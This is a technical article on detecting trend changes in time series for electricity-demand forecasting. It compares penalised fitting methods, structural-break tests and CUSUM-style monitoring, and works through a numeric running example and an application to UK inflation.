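The slowdown in US electricity demand after 2007 is obvious on a graph drawn today. Planners usually have a shorter, noisier series, and must use it to decide how many times growth changed and when. Finding these changes in a completed history takes five steps.

1. Remove the seasonal pattern, preferably by estimating it together with the trend. A moving average also removes it, but makes neighbouring readings more alike, which can create false changes.
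2. Choose a model. If only the growth rate changed, the trend lines on either side should meet. If demand may also have jumped, they need not.
3. Choose a penalty, which is the improvement in fit that each extra change must provide.
4. Search for the number and dates of changes with the lowest total cost, then repeat with higher and lower penalties.
5. Compare the dates with known events, such as recessions, price rises and the arrival or departure of large customers. Check too whether the company changed how it measures demand.

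Matching a change to an event, the last step, provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because most years contain some event that could explain a change. A match is stronger evidence if the analyst listed the likely events before fitting the model.

### The broken-line model

A trend made of straight lines that meet at each change can be written as

f(t) = α + βt + γ₁(t − τ₁)₊ + … + γ_K(t − τ_K)₊.

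Here β is the initial growth per period, K is the number of changes, τ₁ is the date of the first change and γ₁ is the amount by which growth changes then. The notation (x)₊ means x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so each term has no effect before its date. Each reading is f(t) plus noise with standard deviation σ. The fit minimises

(sum of squared errors)/σ² + pK,

where p is the penalty for each change. Without a penalty, adding changes would keep improving the fit until the line passed through every reading.

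In *cpop*, a guide to software for fitting this model, Fearnhead and Grose (2022) recommend a penalty of p = 2 log n for n readings, where log is the natural logarithm. The factor of 2 arises because each change adds two unknowns, its date and its size, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing between models, penalizes each unknown by log n. The recommended penalty suits independent, normally distributed noise whose standard deviation the analyst knows or can estimate well.

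Analysts often estimate the noise from second differences, y(t + 1) − 2y(t) + y(t − 1). These are zero on a straight line, so away from trend changes they contain only noise. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the variance of these differences is 6σ².

### No, one or two changes in the running example

Suppose the 40 quarterly readings fall at the ends of the quarters, so growth slows at the 32nd. Growth per quarter falls from 12.5 to 5, so γ = −7.5. Fryzlewicz (2026), in *LABS*, gives an exact formula for how much one correctly placed change reduces the squared error when there is no noise:

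γ² × uv(u − 1)(v − 1)(2uv − u − v + 2) / [6(u + v − 2)(u + v − 1)(u + v)],

where u is the number of readings up to the change and v is one more than the number after it. With u = 32 and v = 9, the reduction is 5,622, or 25.0 after dividing by σ² = 225. The penalty is 2 log 40 = 7.4.

Noise adds about 1 to the scaled squared error for each reading, and each coefficient the analyst fits reduces that total by 1. The table gives averages over many possible draws of the noise, with the dates fixed in advance.

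| Changes | Scaled squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 0 | 63.0 |
| One, at year 8 | 37.0 | 7.4 | 44.4 |
| Two, at year 8 and one other date | 36.0 | 14.8 | 50.8 |

The model with one change has the lowest total of error plus penalty. If the noise were redrawn many times, adding a change at year 8 would reduce the error by more than the penalty about 99% of the time. At a date with no real change, noise alone would produce such a reduction about 0.7% of the time. The chance of finding at least one false change is higher than 0.7%, because the search tries many dates and keeps the one that reduces the error most.

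If growth had slowed one year before the end of the data instead of two, the reduction would be only 5.3, less than the penalty. Very recent changes therefore need other methods, which the next section describes.

### Tests at one date, any date and several dates

The oldest formal approach is a test that the economist Gregory Chow described in 1960, for a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date. Let S₀ be the squared error of the single line and S₁ the combined squared error of the two lines. The test statistic is

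F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(n − 4)].

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and n − 4 is the number of readings minus the four coefficients of the two lines. With average noise in the running example, S₀ is 63 and S₁ is 36 in scaled units, so F is about 13.5, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.3.

Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result at one date may reflect a change at another. In the running example, a test at year 7 would probably be significant too. The threshold is also too low if the analyst picked the date by looking at the graph, because that amounts to testing many dates and reporting the most significant one.

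When the date is unknown, the analyst calculates F at every eligible date and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. The eligible dates usually leave out the first and last 15% of the sample, because a line fitted to very few readings is unreliable. Published thresholds assume that the explanatory variables have a stable average size, which a time trend does not have. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap instead. The basic bootstrap has the following steps.

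1. Fit the model with no changes and keep the residuals, the differences between the readings and the fitted line.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number, such as +1 or −1 with equal chance, and add the results back to the line.
3. Find the largest F in this artificial series, which contains no real change.
4. Repeat several hundred times. The value that 5% of the artificial series exceed becomes the threshold.

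Giving the residuals random signs also removes any correlation between neighbouring ones, so the model must already account for autocorrelation, the tendency of one reading's noise to resemble the next reading's.

To find several trend changes whose dates are unknown, economists commonly use a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. With 40 readings, there are 575,757 ways to place five changes in the gaps between them. The method uses a dynamic programming algorithm that reuses earlier results instead of trying every combination.

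1. Fit a line to every sufficiently long stretch of readings and record its squared error. With a minimum of six readings there are 630 stretches.
2. For each possible end date, find the best single change by adding the errors of the two stretches on either side.
3. To place two changes, try each date for the later one. Add the error of the final stretch to the best one-change result for the data before it.
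4. Continue in the same way for three or more changes.

To choose the number of trend changes, the analyst tests no changes against one, then one against two, and so on, stopping at the first nonsignificant result. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%.

Binary segmentation, a simpler strategy, finds the best single change, splits the data there and searches each half. It can fail badly for changes in slope. Fryzlewicz gives the example of a series that rises for 200 readings, stays flat for 200 and falls for 200. Even without noise, the best single change is near reading 300, in the middle of the flat stretch. LABS, Fryzlewicz's modified version, searches both halves, then looks again for the original change between the nearest changes it found on either side. If that stretch is straight,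 LABS drops the original change.

### Jumps, separate lines and joined lines

Much of the standard software looks for jumps between constant levels, so it fits a growing series with a staircase. Suppose 40 readings rise by exactly 12.5 every quarter. With the penalty of 7.4 and σ set to 15, the best-scoring fit has ten steps of four quarters each. The software would report nine jumps in a series whose trend never changes, and a planner might spend a long time looking for events to explain them.

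Taking differences first turns a change in slope into a jump, but noise makes the jump hard to detect. In the running example, growth falls by 7.5 a quarter, while the noise in the quarterly differences has a standard deviation of 21. Including the slowdown in the model reduces the scaled squared error by only 0.8, far below the penalty for adding a change.

PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", is a widely used search method that can fit either constant levels or separate lines. It works through the data in order. At each date it calculates the lowest cost so far by trying every earlier date as the most recent change:

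lowest cost to t = minimum over s of [lowest cost to s + error from s to t + penalty].

PELT permanently drops a date s once the cost up to date t with s as the last change, even without the penalty for that change, exceeds the lowest cost up to t, because later readings can't make s the best choice. According to *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), which introduced the method, this makes computing time grow in proportion to the length of the data if the number of changes does too. The time saved matters for years of hourly load data but not for 40 quarterly readings.

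PELT's shortcut requires each segment's error to be independent of the height at which the previous segment ended. If the lines must meet, each line starts at the height where the previous one ended, so the best fit after a change depends on the fit before it. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains that the calculation therefore has to carry forward both the dates and the fitted heights. CPOP, the method in Fearnhead and Grose's software, does this by storing the lowest penalized error for every possible height at each date.

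CPOP can cover infinitely many possible heights because, for any given set of earlier change dates, the cost is a parabola in the height, which three numbers describe completely. It keeps only the parabolas that are lowest at some height. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) introduced the method and reported that, with 1,000 readings, it kept fewer than 20 parabolas on average at every date.

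Making the lines meet also gives a more precise estimate of recent growth. In the running example, fitting a separate line to the last eight readings estimates the new growth rate with a standard error of 9.3 units a year. If the lines are joined and the date of the change is known, the standard error falls to 5.4, because the earlier data help to fix the height at which the new line starts. The assumption that the lines meet is wrong if demand jumped. Joined lines can only approximate a jump with two slope changes close together, so such a pair may be a sign of a level shift.

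### Penalties on the size of a change

CPOP charges the same penalty for a large change as for a small one. Trend filtering instead charges for size, by minimising

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the absolute changes in slope).

The setting λ controls flexibility, with larger values giving a straighter trend. This problem is much easier to solve, but one slowdown of 30 units a year adds the same penalty as three slowdowns of 10, so trend filtering tends to replace one sharp bend with several gentle ones. In one of Maidstone and colleagues' tests, which used a series with seven real changes, trend filtering found an average of 16 changes with 1,408 readings and 29 with 5,632. CPOP found the right number in over 99% of the trials of this kind.

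When Maidstone and colleagues simulated trend changes of many sizes, many of them small, trend filtering gave the most accurate estimate of the underlying path, but more than 40% of the changes it detected were false. It is therefore a poor way to date a slowdown, though it is reasonable for drawing a smooth trend.

Prophet, forecasting software from Facebook, fits its trend in a similar way. By default, it places 25 possible changes evenly across the first 80% of the history. It uses a prior distribution in which most changes are close to zero, and the most likely fit under this prior is the same as the fit with a penalty on the absolute size of the changes. The "changepoint prior scale" setting, 0.05 by default, controls the scale of this distribution, and a larger value allows sharper bends in the trend. Prophet also uses the changes it fits to simulate future ones, which affects its forecast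 ranges.

Both defaults matter in the running example. The last possible date for a trend change is the 32nd reading, exactly when growth slowed. If growth had slowed a year later, Prophet could not have placed the change at the right date. The penalty also shrinks the estimated slowdown. If year 8 were the only candidate date, the default scale would put the fall in growth at about 23 units a year instead of 30, and recent growth at about 26 instead of 20. The other 24 candidates would change these figures somewhat.

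Trend indicator saturation, which Hendry and other econometricians developed, uses significance tests instead. The analyst creates a broken-trend variable for every date in the sample. There are too many to fit at once, so a program adds them in blocks, keeps the significant ones from each block and tests those together. The significance level controls how flexible the trend is. With 40 irrelevant variables and a 1% level, the program would keep 0.4 false changes on average. The same search can include variables for outliers and level shifts, so the program doesn't have to treat a single bad quarter as a change in trend.

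### False changes from persistent noise

Demand often stays above or below its trend for several quarters, for example after a mild winter or during a recession. Most of these methods can mistake this for a change in growth. Suppose the noise in the running example had the same standard deviation of 15 but a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring quarters. At a date near the middle of a series with no real change, the chance that noise alone would improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty rises from 0.7% to about 14%.

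The usual noise estimate, which is based on second differences, makes this worse. Persistent noise changes little from one quarter to the next, so the estimated standard deviation would be about 8.5 instead of 15. Slow movements would then look too large to be noise, and the chance of finding a false change at that date would be about 40%.

Fearnhead and Grose advise raising the penalty when the noise is positively correlated. The analyst would need a penalty of about 25 to bring the false-alarm rate at this date back to 0.7%. But fitting the real slowdown reduces the error by about the same amount, so the method would miss it about half the time. No penalty avoids both false alarms and missed changes when the series is this short and the noise is this persistent.

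Another option is to plot the squared error against the number of changes and look for the point where the error stops falling quickly. In the running example with independent noise, the first change removes 41% of the squared error, and an arbitrary second change removes about 3%. Fearnhead and Grose used such a plot to find the correct number of changes, ten, in a simulated series with correlated noise.

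Abdikhadir (2025), in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis*, uses a similar rule because standard criteria, including BIC, tend to select too many changes when errors are autocorrelated. The method fits a trend made of joined segments, a seasonal pattern made of sine and cosine waves, and autocorrelated errors, re-estimating each in turn. It can stop adding changes when the next one would reduce the squared error by less than a set share, such as 20%. Abdikhadir acknowledges that the choice is harder when trends are less pronounced.

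The problem is more fundamental if the noise has long memory, so that correlations fade slowly and a departure can influence readings for years. Nikseresht (2026) proved in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* that if a long-memory series has no breaks and BIC is applied as though the noise were independent, the probability of finding at least one false level shift approaches 1 as the series grows longer.

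A parameter d, between 0 and 0.5, measures the strength of the memory. With n readings, the best-placed false break reduces the squared error by an amount that grows as n^(2d), while the penalty grows only as log n. If d = 0.3, going from 1,000 readings to 100,000 multiplies the reduction by 16 and the penalty by less than 2, so more data makes a false finding more likely. The proof covers only jumps in level, but slow departures can also look like changes in slope, so the same danger is likely there.

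In Nikseresht's simulations of series with long memory (d = 0.3) and no breaks, the standard method found 3.3 breaks on average, while a method that estimated breaks and memory together found 0.1. On daily electricity load from New England and PJM, the standard method found six breaks in each series, the most he allowed, while the joint method found four in New England and one in PJM. Estimating memory first and then breaks doesn't solve the problem, because real level shifts also make a series look as though it has long memory.

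### Missed changes and uncertain dates

Outliers and extreme noise can cause clusters of false changes, because the fitted line bends to reach a few unusual readings. Setting a minimum segment length prevents this. One of Fearnhead and Grose's examples had three real changes and noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. CPOP found 11 changes without a minimum, and a minimum of 10 readings removed the false clusters.

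But a minimum that is too long moves or hides real changes. The first two real changes in that example were at readings 25 and 50. With a minimum of 30, CPOP placed them at 30 and 60, and with a minimum of 40 it missed the first altogether.

A minimum segment length harms forecasts most at the end of the data. In the running example, a three-year minimum would rule out the true date of the change, which is only two years before the forecast origin. Without noise, the best allowed date is year 7, and the fitted growth after it is 32 units a year. The fit looks good and correctly shows a slowdown, but it overstates current growth by 12 units a year. Trimming 15% from each end of the data causes the same problem for any change in the last year and a half.

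Even with no minimum, the data give only a rough date for the trend change. The table shows how much placing a single change at different dates reduces the scaled squared error in the running example, without noise.

| Date of the change | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 7.5 | Year 8 | Year 8.5 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 16.3 | 21.4 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 18.6 |

Placing the change six months early or late lowers the reduction by less than 2 units, a difference that noise can easily reverse. An approximate 95% range for the date includes all dates whose reduction is within 3.8 units of the best. Here, that range runs from year 7 to about year 8.75. An error in the date also affects the estimated growth rate, because a date that is too early mixes some of the old growth into the new line.

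Boldea and Hall explain that, in regression models with breaks in their coefficients, a longer history generally doesn't reveal the exact date of a break, though it does give a more precise estimate of the break's position as a fraction of the sample. The estimated date also depends on what the model allows to change. Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), in *sysbreak*, found a break in the US economy in 1982 when they let every coefficient in a three-variable model change, and in 1985 when they let only the effects of house prices change.

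Daily data can give much narrower date ranges for level shifts. Nikseresht's 95% ranges for the four New England breaks extend 11 to 44 days either side of the estimated date. The range for a break in September 2008 includes the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which is a plausible match. However, these breaks are changes in the level of demand and its response to temperature, not in its long-term growth.

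### How the methods compare

Fryzlewicz compared LABS with five other methods for slope changes on simulated data. Ten of the test series contained changes, and all had independent, normally distributed noise. The table gives the share of trials in which each method found the right number of changes. The last column gives the number each method found in yearly world temperatures from 1850 to 2025, where the true number is unknown.

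| Method | One change, high noise | Average of ten series | Changes in world temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPOP | 94% | 84% | 7 |
| LABS | 98% | 83% | 3 |
| NOT | 98% | 73% | 3 |
| Isolate-Detect | 96% | 66% | 3 |
| TrendSegment | 65% | 36% | 1 |
| MOSUM | 4% | 24% | 3 |

NOT tests many random stretches of data and prioritises the shortest ones that contain a change. Isolate-Detect expands its stretches gradually, TrendSegment merges small segments into larger ones, and MOSUM compares neighbouring windows. MOSUM allows for a jump at each change, so it cannot use the fact that the trend lines meet there. Several of the series also had changes too close together for MOSUM to handle.

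The single-change test is the closest to the running example. By Fryzlewicz's formula, modelling its change reduces the scaled squared error by 33, compared with 25 in the running example, so the test is slightly easier. The first four methods are hard to tell apart on this test, especially because Fryzlewicz ran CPOP only 50 times and the others 500. They differ more on series with many changes, which are less common in a few decades of demand data. Fryzlewicz chose the tests and also designed LABS, so the tests may favour it.

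CPOP performed best on average on simulated data but found the most changes in the temperature record, including separate ones in 1876 and 1877. Yearly temperatures are autocorrelated, which may explain some of the extra changes. All six methods found that warming sped up in the second half of the twentieth century, but their dates for the change range from 1968 to 1977. A planner can run two or three methods on the same series and doubt any change that only one of them finds.

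### Whether finding changes improves forecasts

A method can date past changes accurately without improving forecasts, because a forecast depends mainly on the last growth rate. In the running example, however, finding the slowdown helps a great deal. If growth stays at 20 units a year, a broken line with the change at year 8 gives unbiased forecasts, with an error standard deviation of about 38 units at five years ahead. The single straight line has a smaller standard deviation, 17 units, but its forecasts are about 169 units too high on average (the earlier figure of 173 was for readings dated at the middle of each quarter).

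A false change can also make the forecast much worse. Suppose growth had never slowed, but noise made the method insert a change at year 8. With a penalty of 7.4, the method would insert the change only if it altered growth by at least 16 units a year. The five-year forecast would then be at least 92 units above or below the straight line's forecast, which would have been unbiased.

Nikseresht's results for electricity load show a similar risk. Leaving out breaks raised the average percentage error of his forecasts by 3.1% in New England and 1.7% in PJM, relative to the full method. Using the breaks that the standard method found raised it by 7.8% and 9.1%. The false breaks increased the error more than ignoring the real ones did, because they led the model to discard useful data. These were next-day forecasts that used actual temperatures, so the effects may be very different in size for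 forecasts several years ahead.

Other recent evidence also comes from short horizons. Abdikhadir's broken-trend model was more accurate than six established methods, including Prophet, on 72 series from a 2016 forecasting competition, with horizons of up to a year. It also handled seasonality and autocorrelation differently from the other methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding trend changes. Hendry reports that testing whether recent errors reflect an outlier, a level shift or a broken trend greatly improved one-step-ahead forecasts of UK inflation.

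None of these studies tested demand forecasts several years ahead, where a wrong slope matters most. A planner can run that test with a rolling-origin evaluation, provided they repeat the search for trend changes at each origin, using only data up to that origin.

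## Recognising a trend change that has just begun

A forecaster can misdate an old change in trend with little effect on the forecast, but a mistake about the most recent change affects it directly. The most recent change is also the hardest to detect, because the fewest observations have been made since it began.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose the forecaster in the running example knows the old trend exactly. After growth slows, demand falls short of the old path by 7.5 units in the first quarter, 15 in the second and 7.5j in quarter j, plus noise with a standard deviation of 15. The best estimate of the change in quarterly growth gives later shortfalls more weight, because they are larger. Its standard error after n quarters is 15 divided by the square root of 1² + 2² + … + n². Dividing the true change by this standard error gives the expected test statistic:

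(7.5/15) × √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6).

After two quarters the sum of squares is 5 and the statistic is 1.1, which noise alone could easily produce. The table compares this ideal case with less favourable ones. In all of them, the forecaster knows which date to test.

| Readings | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, old trend known | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Quarterly, old trend estimated from 32 readings | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
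| Quarterly, old trend known, correlation of 0.6 between neighbours | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| One reading a year, old trend known | – | 2.0 | – | 4.5 |

If the old trend has to be estimated, a test at the 1% level would detect the slowdown about 6% of the time after six months, 37% after a year and 85% after eighteen months.

Autocorrelation slows detection because neighbouring readings repeat some of the same information. With a correlation of 0.6, two years of readings provide slightly less evidence than eighteen months of independent ones. If a forecaster ignores the correlation, a test designed to give false alarms 1% of the time would give them about 8% of the time after four quarters and 11% after six.

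Yearly data lengthen the wait. With yearly peaks, the forecaster has two chances in two years to notice the slowdown. Annual totals average out some of the noise, but they make it harder to tell when growth slowed. If growth slows in the middle of a year, that year's total gives an expected statistic of only 0.8. The next year's total raises it to 4.6, but that year ends eighteen months after the slowdown began, and statisticians may take months more to publish the figure.

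Smaller changes take longer to detect, though size matters less for slopes than for levels. Halving the size of a level shift quadruples the time needed to reach a given test statistic. Halving a slope change lengthens the time by only about 60%, because the gap between actual demand and the old trend keeps growing. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) also finds that detection time is proportional to the inverse square of the shift's size, apart from a logarithmic factor, for the kind of shift it studies. It identifies two other sources of delay, the strength of evidence the forecaster requires before raising an alarm and not knowing when the change began.

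### Monitoring signed errors

Instead of testing for a new trend every quarter, forecasters can watch the errors of their existing forecast, which should scatter around zero until something changes. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, argue that this can be faster than refitting a model with breaks. Refitting a model with a yearly seasonal pattern may require a full year of data after the change, whereas the existing forecast already accounts for the season.

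Their method adapts the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a technique that E. S. Page published in 1954.

1. Train the forecasting model on a period without changes, and record its average error there.
2. Subtract that average from each new one-step-ahead error and keep a running total.
3. Find the largest gap between today's total and any earlier total.
4. Raise an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit, which depends on the noise and on how long monitoring has lasted.

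Because the second step subtracts the average error, the method responds only to new bias. A forecast that was 30 units too high during training and stays 30 units too high would never trigger an alarm. Grundy and colleagues built the method to find changes, so a planner who also wants to find an older bias has to check the average error separately.

A slowdown is easier to detect from the errors of a frozen trend than from the errors of a forecast that is updated each quarter. If the forecaster freezes the old trend at the date of the slowdown, the errors in the first year are 7.5, 15, 22.5 and 30, which sum to 75. Noise gives that sum a standard deviation of 30, so the statistic is 2.5, nearly as good as the 2.7 from the best estimate. If the forecaster instead starts again from the latest reading each quarter and adds the old growth of 12.5, the expected error stays at 7.5. The four errors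 then sum to 30, with a standard deviation of 21, so the statistic is 1.4. It takes two years to reach 2.8.

Adaptive models hide a change in the same way. Grundy and colleagues give the example of an autoregressive model, in which each forecast depends partly on the previous reading. If that reading has a weight of 0.8, a level shift of 60 units causes an error of 60 in the first period but only 12 in each later period. These smaller errors mean better forecasts, but they leave little evidence of the shift.

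It therefore makes sense to keep two forecasts. The published one can use the latest reading, while a frozen one serves only as a reference for monitoring. The reference needs occasional renewal because its trend is an estimate. In the running example, a line fitted to 32 quarterly readings and extended five years has a standard error of about 10 units, two-thirds of the noise in a single reading. That error alone could set off false alarms. Renewing the reference too often can hide a real change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that once the reference data and the recent data both come from after the change, there is no difference left to detect.

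### Tracking signals and control charts

Planning software often uses a simpler tool, the tracking signal. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes one for retailers. The software divides the total of the signed errors by the mean absolute deviation, a smoothed average of the errors' sizes. If the result exceeds a limit, the software sends a planner a message to check the model.

A plain running total can give false alarms because old errors keep their full weight. With noise of 15 units, the mean absolute deviation is about 12, and the total after 16 quarters has a standard deviation of 60 even if the forecast is unbiased. With a limit of 4, the signal would then be outside the limits 42% of the time. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found that published limits could produce false-alarm rates very different from those advertised, and that a signal based on smoothed errors,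 in which old errors gradually lose weight, worked substantially better than the unweighted total.

Factories use control charts, which flag readings unusually far from the average. *Automating Data Monitoring* (Li, Cezeaux and Yu, 2019) notes that a steady trend or an ordinary season can set them off in business data. The charts work better on forecast errors, but they are still slow to detect a change in slope. One set of rules the paper tested raises an alarm when one reading is more than four standard deviations from the average, two of the last three are more than three away on the same side, or eight in a row are more than one away on the same side. Without noise, the slowdown in the running example would first trigger an alarm in its eighth quarter.

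Li and colleagues propose modelling trend changes, level shifts, seasonality and autocorrelation together, and refitting the model every month. Refitting has the drawback Grundy and colleagues describe, but it estimates the growth rate before and after the change, which a cumulative-sum alarm doesn't.

### False alarms and delay

A forecaster who runs an independent 5% test for a trend change every quarter will get a false alarm every five years on average, and has an 87% chance of at least one in ten years, even if the trend never changes. Statisticians therefore describe a monitoring method by two averages, which *CHASM* (2026) defines as the time to a false alarm when nothing has changed and the delay in detecting a real change. A good method has a long time to a false alarm and a short detection delay, but requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alarm lengthens both.

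The table shows this trade-off for a common version of the cumulative sum. Each quarter, the forecaster divides the frozen forecast's error by 15, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it is negative. The subtraction makes the total drift back to zero while the forecast is unbiased. The table assumes independent normal noise and a known old trend, and covers only forecasts that are too high. The last column leaves out noise, which would make some alarms earlier and others later.

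| Limit | Average time to a false alarm | Quarter in which the slowdown reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 4th |
| 3 | 29 years | 4th |
| 4 | 84 years | 5th |
| 5 | 233 years | 5th |

A stricter limit delays detection only slightly here because the errors are growing. For a level shift of 15 units, the total would rise by only 0.5 a quarter, so raising the limit from 2 to 5 would delay detection by another year and a half. The false-alarm times are optimistic because real demand has persistent noise. A utility that monitors a hundred districts should also expect a hundred times as many false alarms as one that monitors a single series.

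Some forecasters want a guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below, say, 5%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* proves that every such method must become less sensitive as time passes, so a change in the twentieth year takes longer to detect than the same change in the second. For planning, it seems better to accept an occasional false alarm, because it takes up only a few days of an analyst's time.

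*A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy* (Chiu, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) makes a related argument about central banks. The usual tests guard so strongly against false positives that they often miss real breakdowns in small samples, so the paper proposes a procedure that takes account of the consequences of missing one. In the running example, when the old trend is estimated, moving from a 1% to a 10% significance level raises the chance of detecting the slowdown after one year from 37% to 73%. A planner about to commit to a large plant could reasonably accept the extra false positives.

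### Tests for a breakdown in accuracy

Economists have also developed tests for "forecast breakdown", which Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi defined in 2009 as a model doing worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. The usual version checks for a jump in the average squared error. Like any squared measure, it doesn't distinguish bias from a loss of precision.

*Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (Kreye and Sibbertsen, 2024) extended a test for breakdowns in forecast accuracy to series with long memory. In simulations, a standard test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them up to 11% of the time, and the new test up to about 7%. Kreye and Sibbertsen fitted the forecasting model once and kept it fixed, because a model that keeps adapting makes the errors before and after the break too similar.

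They applied the test to daily wholesale electricity prices from 2015 to May 2024. In all five European countries they studied, forecast accuracy broke down between late July and late November 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. The results for five American trading hubs were mixed. The test was run on completed data and the price rise was very large, so we can learn little from it about how soon a forecaster would have noticed the change. Kreye and Sibbertsen also caution that a breakdown doesn't always mean the model needs changing, since greater volatility alone can cause one.

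### Correcting the forecast after large errors

An alarm does not show whether the cause is an outlier, a level shift or a slope change. Forecasters have long made do with an intercept correction, which shifts the model's forecast by its latest error. Castle and colleagues recount that economists used to dismiss these corrections as "con adjustments". Hendry once asked a Federal Reserve economist why anyone would adjust a good model's forecasts, but he changed his mind after advising a British parliamentary committee in 1991. He later worked with Clements on a theory of why the corrections help.

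An ordinary intercept correction treats every error as a level shift. In their article on large forecast errors, published online in October 2025, Castle and colleagues use a one-off correction to find out which kind of change has occurred.

1. When a one-step-ahead error is too large to be noise, add a variable to the model for that date alone. The variable absorbs the unusual reading, so the fitted trend stays as it was.
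2. Forecast the next reading from the old trend. If that error is also large, has the same sign and is bigger than the last, add another one-off variable.
3. Try replacing the separate variables with a single level shift, a straight broken trend or a broken trend that flattens over time. Keep the replacement that leaves the separate variables with nothing to explain.
4. Forecast from the new model until another large error appears, then start again.

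In yearly readings of the running example, the first error after growth slows is 30. Measured from the old path, the next error would be 0 if the first reading was an outlier, 30 if the level shifted and 60 if the slope changed. The table shows what happens if the forecaster has to choose between these explanations after the first error and then forecasts five years further ahead.

| Response to the first error | Forecast | Error if outlier | Error if level shift | Error if slope change |
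|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old trend | 1,260 | 0 | 30 | 180 |
| Assume a level shift | 1,230 | −30 | 0 | 150 |
| Assume a straight broken trend | 1,080 | −180 | −150 | 0 |
| Assume a flattening broken trend | 1,176 | −84 | −54 | 96 |

The flattening trend uses the logarithm of time since the change, so its departure from the old path grows more and more slowly. This limits the error if the forecaster has mistaken an outlier for a trend change, but it misses about half of a lasting slowdown at this distance. It is also hard to choose between the two broken trends early, because their forecasts for the second year differ by 12.5 units, less than the noise in one reading.

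Noise makes the straight broken trend very imprecise at first. A single reading that is 15 units off changes the estimated slowdown by 15 units a year and the forecast for five years after that reading by 90 units. Waiting for a second reading, as the procedure normally requires, cuts the standard deviation of a five-year forecast to about 47 units.

### Detection rates in the simulation

Castle and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial series with 80 readings before a change in trend, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. Detection depended on the ratio of the change in growth per period to the standard deviation of the noise. When this ratio was at least 4, the first reading after the change was significant at the 1% level more than 90% of the time. When it was at least 2, the second reading was significant that often. By the fourth or fifth reading, the procedure easily detected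 changes of almost any size they tried.

They then compared forecasts one to five periods ahead. After a large change, a straight broken trend estimated from a single reading beat the alternatives, and after a moderate change it did so from the second reading. The flattening trend was still biased but did better than ignoring the change. The one-off correction alone gave slightly worse forecasts than doing nothing, as expected, since its purpose is to identify the change.

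Using a broken trend when the trend had not changed made the forecasts less accurate. The loss of accuracy was greatest after one reading and had not disappeared after four. Castle and colleagues call it small, and suggest averaging the two kinds of broken trend to reduce it. The loss would be larger in a forecast for ten or twenty periods ahead.

The running example is harder than these tests. Its ratio is 2 for yearly readings but only 0.5 for quarterly ones, half the smallest change in the forecast comparison. The shortfall takes until the eighth quarter to reach four standard deviations, the size at which a single reading is significant more than 90% of the time. A forecaster with quarterly data would do better to combine the readings, as a cumulative sum does, than to wait for a single large error. The simulation also placed the change exactly where the procedure began testing, so it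 leaves out the added difficulty of searching for the date.

### UK inflation from 2021 to 2024

Castle and colleagues applied the procedure to British consumer prices, which rose rapidly after the pandemic and again after Russia invaded Ukraine. They first fitted a trend to the logarithm of the monthly price level from January 2010 to March 2021 and found ten earlier changes using trend indicator saturation. Then they moved forward one month at a time, as a forecaster would have.

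They found four more changes. After the forecasts for April and May 2021 were both much too low, they replaced the two corrections with a flattening broken trend, which forecast well until September. Large errors in October and November 2021 led to a straight broken trend, dated from August, and errors in April and May 2022 led to another flattening one. Price rises slowed in October 2023, and a single large error led to a fourth broken trend. Over the three years the procedure made seven large errors, whereas a model that kept the old trend would have been wrong for long periods.

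The best-known result is the forecast for the 16 months from June 2022 to September 2023. It tracked annual inflation to its peak of over 9% and through the first eight monthly falls. The typical error in the price level was 0.47%. Castle and colleagues used two readings to choose the shape of the new trend and only one to estimate its size.

There are several reasons not to expect the same success with demand. Castle and colleagues studied one series after the event, so they already knew how inflation had turned out. Choosing a straight trend after one change and a flattening trend after the other three gave them some freedom to fit what followed. As they acknowledge, annual inflation fell partly because the large price rises of 2022 dropped out of the twelve-month comparison. The forecast was also too high from July 2023, and a formal test rejected it over the whole period.

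The changes were also unusually clear. The corrections for April and May 2022 each had a t-statistic of about 8, whereas in the running example the t-statistics for the first two quarters after the slowdown would average 0.5 and 1. The application is good evidence that a forecaster can respond to a sharp change within two readings, but it doesn't show that anyone could have recognised the slow change in US electricity demand after 2007 that quickly.

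### Whether to use a change near the end of the data

Abdikhadir gives nearly the opposite advice. He concludes that models with breaks near the end of the series "should typically be avoided" because the last slope determines so much of the forecast. He does not test this advice, but the noise calculations above support his concern.

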